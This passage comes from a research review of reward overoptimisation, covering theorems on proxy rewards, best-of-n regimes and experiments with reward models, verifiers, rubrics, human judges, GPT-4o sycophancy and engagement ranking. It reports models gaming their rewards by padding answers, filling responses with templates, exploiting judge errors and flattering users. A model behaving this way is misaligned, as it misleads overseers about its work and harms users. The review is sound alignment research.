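| 30°, on the same side as true reward | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 30°, on the opposite side | +0.50 | +0.94 |

True reward can fall only if the angle between the proxy and true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's outward direction. The second angle shrinks as the optimiser moves from face to face, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation pressure rises. It is less likely if the proxy is close to true reward.

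Karwowski and colleagues then counted how often the fall occurs. They built grid worlds, worlds with a cliff to avoid, tree-shaped worlds and worlds with random rules. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. True reward dropped below an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often the fall occurs with the proxies people use. But it shows that a flawed proxy and a constrained world aren't enough to make a fall the usual outcome.

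### A rule for stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. The designer has to supply an angle θ and be confident that the true reward's direction is no further than this from the proxy's. The optimiser stops as soon as

proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's vector

where distance is measured in the space of frequencies. Below this rate, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall at the next step. Above it, none would (Theorem 1). In the table, the proxy's vector has length 1 and sin 40° is 0.64. The optimiser would therefore continue along the 60° face, where the proxy gains 0.87, and stop at either of the 30° faces, where it gains 0.50.

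When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule, true reward never fell, but stopping early meant missing, on average, between 10% and 44% of reward, depending on the type of world. The rule is designed to be safe for every true reward that θ allows, including many that would have kept rising, such as the one in the last row of the table. If the designer's θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

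### Four regimes

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer the most direct classification of possible curves. They rank outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the earlier derivation of KL divergence for best-of-n. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u. Best-of-n then yields an average true reward of

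f(n) = the average of r(u), weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹

According to their Theorem 1, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four regimes, and their Corollary 3 identifies the regime from the slope of r at the bottom and top of the ranking. The examples and values in the last four columns are calculated from the formula for f:

| Regime | Slope at bottom | Slope at top | Example of r(u) | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
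|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | u | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Rise, then fall | > 0 | < 0 | u − u⁹ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Fall, then rise | < 0 | > 0 | 1 − u + u⁹ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Immediate fall | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues call the second regime "reward hacking" and the third "reward grokking". In reward grokking, a proxy that looks harmful after a few samples proves useful after many.

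*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds the same four shapes for questions with right and wrong answers. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the very highest scores.

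These two tests can disagree. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that scores are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for wrong ones. A right answer beats a wrong one 72% of the time, so best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 61%. But the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so wrong answers eventually supply nearly all the highest scores, and accuracy tends to zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the point where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

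n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

which is about 23 here. This is a rough scale for the turning point and not the exact peak.

### A curve with two peaks

Khalaf and colleagues state Theorem 1 for any true reward that is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere. These conditions are too broad. As a counterexample, let true reward be 1 for outputs that the proxy ranks between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.97 and 0.99, and 0 otherwise. This pattern could arise if a reward model ranked plain correct answers in the middle, confident wrong answers above them, careful correct answers near the top, and answers that exploit its errors at the very top.

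The chance that the best of n draws ranks below u is uⁿ, so

f(n) = 0.55ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ

| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.120 | 0.139 | 0.124 | 0.387 | 0.007 |

True reward rises, falls, rises again to a much higher peak near n = 54, and then falls towards zero, even though best-of-n meets all the theorem's other conditions. Rounding off the corners of r would change these numbers only slightly.

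Raising n makes an output more likely to win only if the output ranks above e^(−1/n). This cutoff is 0.37 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 2 and 0.98 at n = 50. As n grows, the cutoff passes the middle group of good outputs and later the top group. Each group's contribution grows until the cutoff reaches it and then shrinks.

The gap in the proof appears to be at the same place. Khalaf and colleagues multiply true reward by a function that is negative below the cutoff and positive above it. For any given n, the product changes sign at most once along the ranking. They then apply a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which limits how many sign changes can remain after averaging a function in a series of different ways. But the theorem requires the function to stay the same across those averages, and here it changes with n because the cutoff moves.

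Theorem 1 holds for best-of-n if r changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from a more general theorem. Gui and colleagues proved that the best-of-n curve never changes direction more often than r does. In the two-peak example, both change direction three times.

Their argument is based on the average gain from one more sample. A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, and then the result jumps from the old rank to the new one. The chance that this jump passes a given rank u is uⁿ(1 − u). The average gain is therefore the sum of all the rises and falls in r, each weighted by this chance. The rises and falls don't depend on n, so Karlin's result applies. As n grows, average true utility can't change direction more times than r does, though it may change direction fewer times.

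Corollary 3 can also predict the wrong shape, even if r turns only once. Suppose r(u) = u up to a rank of 0.2, and 0.25 × (1 − u) above that. The slope is positive at the bottom and negative at the top, so the corollary predicts a rise followed by a fall. But true reward drops from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.08 at n = 2. The slope at the very bottom describes outputs that best-of-n rarely picks, even at n = 1. The step from n = 1 to n = 2 raises true reward exactly when true reward correlates positively with rank across the whole ranking. The corollary is also ambiguous if r is flat at both ends, because r then meets the conditions for both steady gain and immediate fall.

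Anyone who wants to stop at the best point needs to know whether the curve has one peak or two. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues for choosing n, assumes a single peak. In the two-peak example, someone who stopped at the first decline would get the peak of 0.139 and miss the later one of 0.388. Testing more values of n gives only limited help, because an experiment with n samples reveals little about roughly the top 1/n of the ranking.

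### The reply from competition for resources

People who expect optimising any incomplete proxy to eventually lower true utility can reply that independent error is the special case. In the example of happiness and beauty, the proxy omits beauty, so its error is minus beauty. Once the slack is gone, optimising the proxy makes this error grow, and there is no reason to expect the error to be independent of true utility.

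Best-of-n can be applied to this world too. Suppose it draws feasible states at random, with both floors at 0, and keeps the one with the most happiness. For a given level of happiness, beauty is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and the most that the remaining resources allow:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Most beauty possible | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
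| 3 | 3.58 | 4.79 |
| 3.74 | 2.74 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.55 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Average true utility changes direction only once as the proxy score rises, so the best-of-n curve can have only one peak. The curve starts at about 3.8, the average over all states, and ends at 4.25. If the minimum beauty is −10 instead, it starts at about −1 and ends at −5.7. The error in this example has no heavy tail, because it can never exceed 10. Dependent errors can lower true utility more than independent errors with much heavier tails.

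Kwa and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource constraint as one reason extreme optimisation of a proxy could lower true utility, and they say that independence seems not to hold in practice. They also warn that assumptions weaker than independence may not be enough. In their example, true utility is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true utility, and the error is light-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from outputs in the middle range. They say average true utility tends to 0 as the score rises. It should tend to 1, because outputs at the top of that range need the smallest error to reach a high score, but under independence it would grow without limit.

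Competition for resources doesn't always cause a fall either. The agents that Karwowski and colleagues studied also face trade-offs, since time spent in one state can't be spent in another, but true reward fell in only about a fifth of their cases. This suggests that a fall depends on which trade-offs a world contains. These cases aren't counterexamples to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, which don't cover worlds where some states carry negative rewards and more of everything isn't better.

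For reward models, the evidence on tails favours the reply. Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall when they optimised small reward models, while Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models mostly have light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility shouldn't produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors and true utility are dependent, because features that the reward model overrates also make responses worse. They mention two other possibilities: a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

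## What experiments with reward models show

Experiments can partly settle whether true utility falls after its peak or only levels off, and most have used language models. Researchers optimise a model for a proxy, score its outputs with a measure they trust more, and compare the two scores as optimisation continues. Many of the trusted scores fell, others flattened, and some were still rising when training ended, usually where the proxy was more accurate.

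### A gold model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the experimental design that later studies followed, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family that are small by today's standards. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. On their scale, the starting model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

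Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues summarised the curves with two formulas for the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

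### Where the fitted curves peak

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n:

1. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β.
2. The gold score there is α²/4β.
3. R returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning:

1. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1).
2. The gold score there is β times d.
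3. R returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). This is e times the distance of the peak, and about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so the numbers below use illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
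|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | – | 0.90 (peak) |
| 64 | – | 0.67 |
| 148 | – | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n peaks at about 148 samples. Two-thirds of the peak gain remains at 60,000 samples, and losing the rest would take about 24 million, because KL divergence grows slowly with n. An experiment that stops at 60,000 samples can show the whole gain being lost only if the peak came before about 32 samples. Best-of-n experiments can therefore readily show claim (b), that true utility falls after a peak, but rarely claim (c), that it ends below where it started.

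Both formulas also go to minus infinity as d grows, and Gao and colleagues write that the β term eventually means an unbounded loss. That would be claim (d), but it follows from the formulas they chose, and they did not measure it.

They interpret β as mostly the effect of extremal Goodhart, where optimisation moves the responses away from those the reward model learned from. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a reward model that hasn't learned to use a relevant feature in effect omits it.

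The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt jumps around. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, more than the correct answer did. The gold model therefore has errors too, and optimisation might exploit errors that both models share without lowering the gold score.

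### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In the best-of-n runs, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of α fitted every size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak in these runs because β appears in an exponent. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

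More data also helped, although the improvement was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a large difference, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect.

Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Because the experiment covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that more capable models might actively manipulate the proxy, and that the trends they found might then not hold.

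Gao and colleagues' most practically relevant result is about the KL penalty, which they set to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, a larger penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would. At any given distance from that model, a larger penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that these results may depend heavily on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues' theorems about heavy-tailed scores give a separate reason not to rely on the penalty.

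All of this concerns a fixed proxy. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model as training proceeds. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh data for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

At the peak in the illustration, replacing the reward model once at the halfway point would raise the final gold score from 0.90 to about 1.52. This result is calculated, not measured, and the calculation must break down for large k because the formula fails at very short distances.

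### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a language model on human preferences without first building a reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they take pairs of responses and adjust the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the starting model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The variants use different formulas for the penalty on ranking a pair wrongly.

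In one experiment, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, using three training methods and seven settings for how strongly training held each model near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's summary was better than one written by a person. For all three methods, the share of summaries judged better rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grew.

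Most of the loosely constrained runs with the largest model did best after only a quarter of the training data, and then got worse. They were still on their first pass through the data, so the decline can't be the kind of overfitting that comes from seeing the same examples too often. Rafailov and colleagues instead point out that very different models can satisfy the training objective.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, and it has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't favour either of these two formulas.

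Some runs showed no noticeable decline. The smallest model showed overoptimisation almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Discouraging long summaries changed the curves but didn't remove the rise and fall, so the models had learned to exaggerate more than length.

These runs also have no independent proxy score that keeps rising while quality falls. The trained model defines its own implicit reward, and how accurately that reward predicted people's preferences was only weakly related to the win rate. The experiments show that more optimisation on preference data can make a model worse, but they are less direct evidence about proxies.

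### How much more data can buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models to study how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192.

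Their theory treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let K be the limit on KL divergence, and p the chance that any given response is relevant to a given prompt. The average gain over the starting model then has two upper bounds:

1. For any positive number t, moving the model by at most K nats can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. The lowest value of this expression is σ√(2K).
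2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller bound applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). If p is 0.01, the second bound becomes the smaller one at about 2.6 nats (best-of-34) with 600 comparisons, and at about 8.7 nats (best-of-16,000) with 300,000. Beyond that point, further optimisation can't raise the bound without more data.

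This is a limit on how high the peak can be, and it doesn't imply that true reward falls afterwards. As K grows, the limit rises and then stays flat. True reward never falls in the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable. The proxy there is the expected gold reward of each response given the comparisons, so the gold reward of the chosen response equals its proxy score on average. A larger K only adds options, so it can't lower that score. True reward can fall only if the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation selects, as real reward models often do.

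In the experiments, √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold scores across the proxies. The pattern also held after Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. However, log M fit almost as well in the main test (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M.

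They tested the formula on the highest point of each curve and found that more data raises this peak. An appendix plots complete best-of-n curves for the smallest proxies, but the analysis doesn't measure how far the gold score drops beyond the peak.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers use automatic checks called verifiers in mathematics and programming. If a verifier is exact, the proxy is the true reward and cannot be overoptimised. Most verifiers are inexact. For example, a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

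Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this causes a fall. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). Suppose that training changes these shares as follows:

| Accepted (p) | Wrong among accepted (q) | Correct responses |
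|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% | 56% |
| 95% | 60% | 38% |

The verifier's reward rises throughout training, while correctness rises and then falls. If p is the share of responses the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, correctness starts to fall when p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. The fall can reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence training in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them. Moya and colleagues report such a fall in a language model. They also prove that it can't be detected from the training record alone, which would look the same if every accepted response were correct.

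Experiments with code give mixed results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, using another language model as the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the share of solutions passing real tests peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the real tests. There was only one run per judge.

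A late decline can have causes other than a flawed proxy. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs that the code meets its specification. Its reward on problems outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, but later in the run there were signs of what the paper calls over-optimisation. The same verifier scored the training problems and the held-out ones, so the model was probably overfitting to its training problems rather than exploiting a flawed measure.

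### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies than a reward model is, because it names some qualities and leaves others out.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the classic curve. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, and every 20 steps had a stronger judge grade the models on separate benchmarks. The stronger judge's scores, as percentages, were:

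| Model size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

All six scores peaked and then fell, with the largest model's peaks at around step 200 to 240. In that model's medical run, the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in a judge would shift a curve up or down but couldn't change its shape. Late in training, the responses were mostly templates with repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but contained little else.

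Ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step reduced the damage. With about half of the criteria dropped each time, the largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5, and the peak was no lower. Each criterion still counts about half the time, unlike one omitted entirely, but exploiting any single criterion yields less reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained models with a weak judge and with a strong one, and graded the results with a panel of three leading models.

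With the weak judge, the panel's score improved a little and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still rising at the end. The panel's score alone would suggest that a good enough judge prevents the fall. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further, concluding that training on rubrics is robust to erroneous rewards.

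But Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the strong-judge medical model with the model it started from. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
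| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and only about 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding something. The models learned to write longer responses with more claims, including more wrong ones. This is probably the best evidence from language models that optimisation sacrifices what a proxy omits. The result also supports claim (c), since overall quality ended below where it started. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rewrite the rubric to see whether the losses went away, and they trained only one model per setting.

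Researchers therefore seem to disagree about whether true reward falls partly because they measure different things. The strong-judge run appears to improve steadily when measured by a rubric-based benchmark, but to get worse when measured by overall quality. Sometimes quality stays level. Wahi describes a system whose developers revised its prompt instead of retraining the model. One revision raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

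### Leaving attributes out on purpose

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about incomplete proxies in general, because researchers varied the size of a reward model, its training data or the quality of a judge rather than choosing which attributes the proxy would omit.

A direct test would define a true reward from known attributes, train a model on each proxy that includes some but not all of them, and compare how the true reward changes during training. With four attributes, there are 14 such proxies. No one seems to have published this test for language models.

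The closest experiment is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions by an access-control program, such as why it blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and the researchers could compute exactly which of them mattered to each decision. The true reward combines an explanation's precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and its recall (the share of needed features that it cited). If three features mattered and the model cites all three plus five others, recall is perfect but precision is 3/8, and the combined score is 0.55.

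They then trained the model on altered versions of this reward. Its true score before this training was 0.73.

| Training reward | What it leaves out | Final score on that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Coarse categories (two runs) | Differences between similar features | 0.86 and 0.81 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Decision only | Both precision and recall | 1.00 | 0.71 |
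| Recall only | Precision | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency | Any penalty for irrelevant features | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The sufficiency reward measures whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing extra ones never lowers it. The model padded its explanations with irrelevant features under both this reward and the recall reward. Citing every feature guarantees perfect recall but lowers precision, so the two compete much as attributes compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

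The reward that checked only the decision omitted more but did less harm. The model almost always stated the decision correctly, so nearly every response got full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems exclude this case because they assume that more of a named attribute can always raise the proxy. In practice, a crude proxy that quickly reaches its maximum may be safer than a more detailed one.

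These effects are small, and the uncertainty on each true score is about 0.02. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the sufficiency reward always led to a lower true score than the exact reward. The difference varied in size and was clear in seven of the runs. Doing worse than the exact reward is also a weaker result than falling below the starting point.

Two other experiments used proxies that omitted correctness, with opposite results. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length in its answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. On a smaller test set, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, with no sign of an initial rise.

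Most of this fall came from responses that contained no answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer had to come last, so the model ran out of room after filling the space with legal prose. The token limit works like the resource constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the legal prose and the answer compete for the same tokens. A higher limit might have prevented much of the fall, but Sahoo and Shenk didn't test one.

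*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), by contrast, trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for putting its answer in the right format. By the end, the model used the format 97% of the time, so it could earn almost no more reward. Yet its accuracy had risen, by about a third as much as that of a model trained on correct answers. Formatting doesn't take space away from the answer as padding does, and a clearly marked answer may be easier for the grader to find. The runs lasted only 80 steps, but with the reward so close to its maximum, further training on it would have put little pressure on the model to give worse answers.

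## Whether the fall appears when people are affected or judge the result

A gold reward model is also a proxy, so a falling gold score doesn't prove that people would prefer the earlier outputs. Evidence from people is scarcer. In one experiment from 2020, human judges rated models optimised to different degrees, and their ratings rose and then fell, as described in claim (b). Studies of chatbots, social media and schools mostly compare two points, so they can't locate a peak. Some find that people were worse off than they would have been without the optimisation, as described in claim (c), but only on some outcomes or for some groups.

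### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the language models' summaries.

To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, the researchers trained several models against an early version of it, each with a KL penalty of a different strength. People then compared each model's summaries with the summaries that the original posters had written.

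Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues graph the peak and the fall but don't print the values. One of the heavily optimised models was about 250 nats from the starting model. The two models they chose for their main results, trained against later reward models, were only 14 and 18 nats away.

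This experiment traces a curve and supports (b) directly. The negative correlation suggests that the fall was large, and perhaps that the last summaries were worse than the first. It doesn't prove (c), because a short rise followed by a long decline could produce a negative correlation without ending below the start.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples (about 6.6 nats), to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When they optimised for ROUGE, the quality reported by human judges peaked sooner and much lower than with any of the reward models, then declined faster. ROUGE doesn't measure accuracy or readability, so this is some evidence from human judgements that quality peaks earlier and lower under cruder proxies.

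The labelers were imperfect judges too. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). In an earlier project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by training the labelers, answering their questions and checking their work throughout. This is feasible for short summaries, which a labeler can compare with the original post, but harder when the effects of an output appear weeks later.

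### When people's approval is the proxy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

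This case compares two versions of a model, and OpenAI published no scores for either, so it can't show a peak. It also doesn't fit the model of omitted attributes very well, because the new reward contained more signals than the old one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That sounds more like a proxy with the wrong weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings.

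Whether true utility fell depends on whose judgement counts. Users in the trial approved of the new model, but OpenAI concluded that it was bad for them. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If OpenAI was right, the update is an example of (c), with the previous version as the starting point.

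A later experiment measured how approval and well-being diverge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with talk of its own feelings and experiences). About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

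Ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness about parting from them. After the four weeks, their emotional health was no different from that of people who had talked to the cold versions (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations).

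This curve, measured in people, has a peak like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but its axes are different. The horizontal axis is the strength of one trait rather than optimisation pressure, and the vertical axis is approval, which a developer would use as the proxy, rather than true utility. Someone who tuned the model to maximise ratings would stop at moderate warmth, because more warmth would lower them. The experiment therefore supports neither (b) nor (c) for well-being, at least over a month. It does show that ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly train on, can favour a trait that brings no measurable benefit. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at a strength of about 0.28.

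### Engagement on social media

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a recommender system as their illustration, and some of the best human data comes from real recommenders. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting how users would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform than chronological order did.

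Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 users about the first ten tweets that each ordering would have shown them. Participants said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. The table gives the difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Change from chronological order |
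|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |

If true utility is what users say they want, engagement ranking left them slightly better off overall, so (c) fails, though it holds for political tweets alone. Because the audit compares only two points, we can't tell whether the overall gain comes from a feed that is still improving or one that has passed its peak but not yet lost all its gains.

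The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either. Milli and colleagues point out that people may already write the kind of tweets the algorithm rewards, and that the algorithm influences whom they follow. Both effects would make the chronological feed resemble the ranked one, so the audit may understate what engagement ranking has changed. On the other hand, the audit measured reactions to individual tweets, which may not last.

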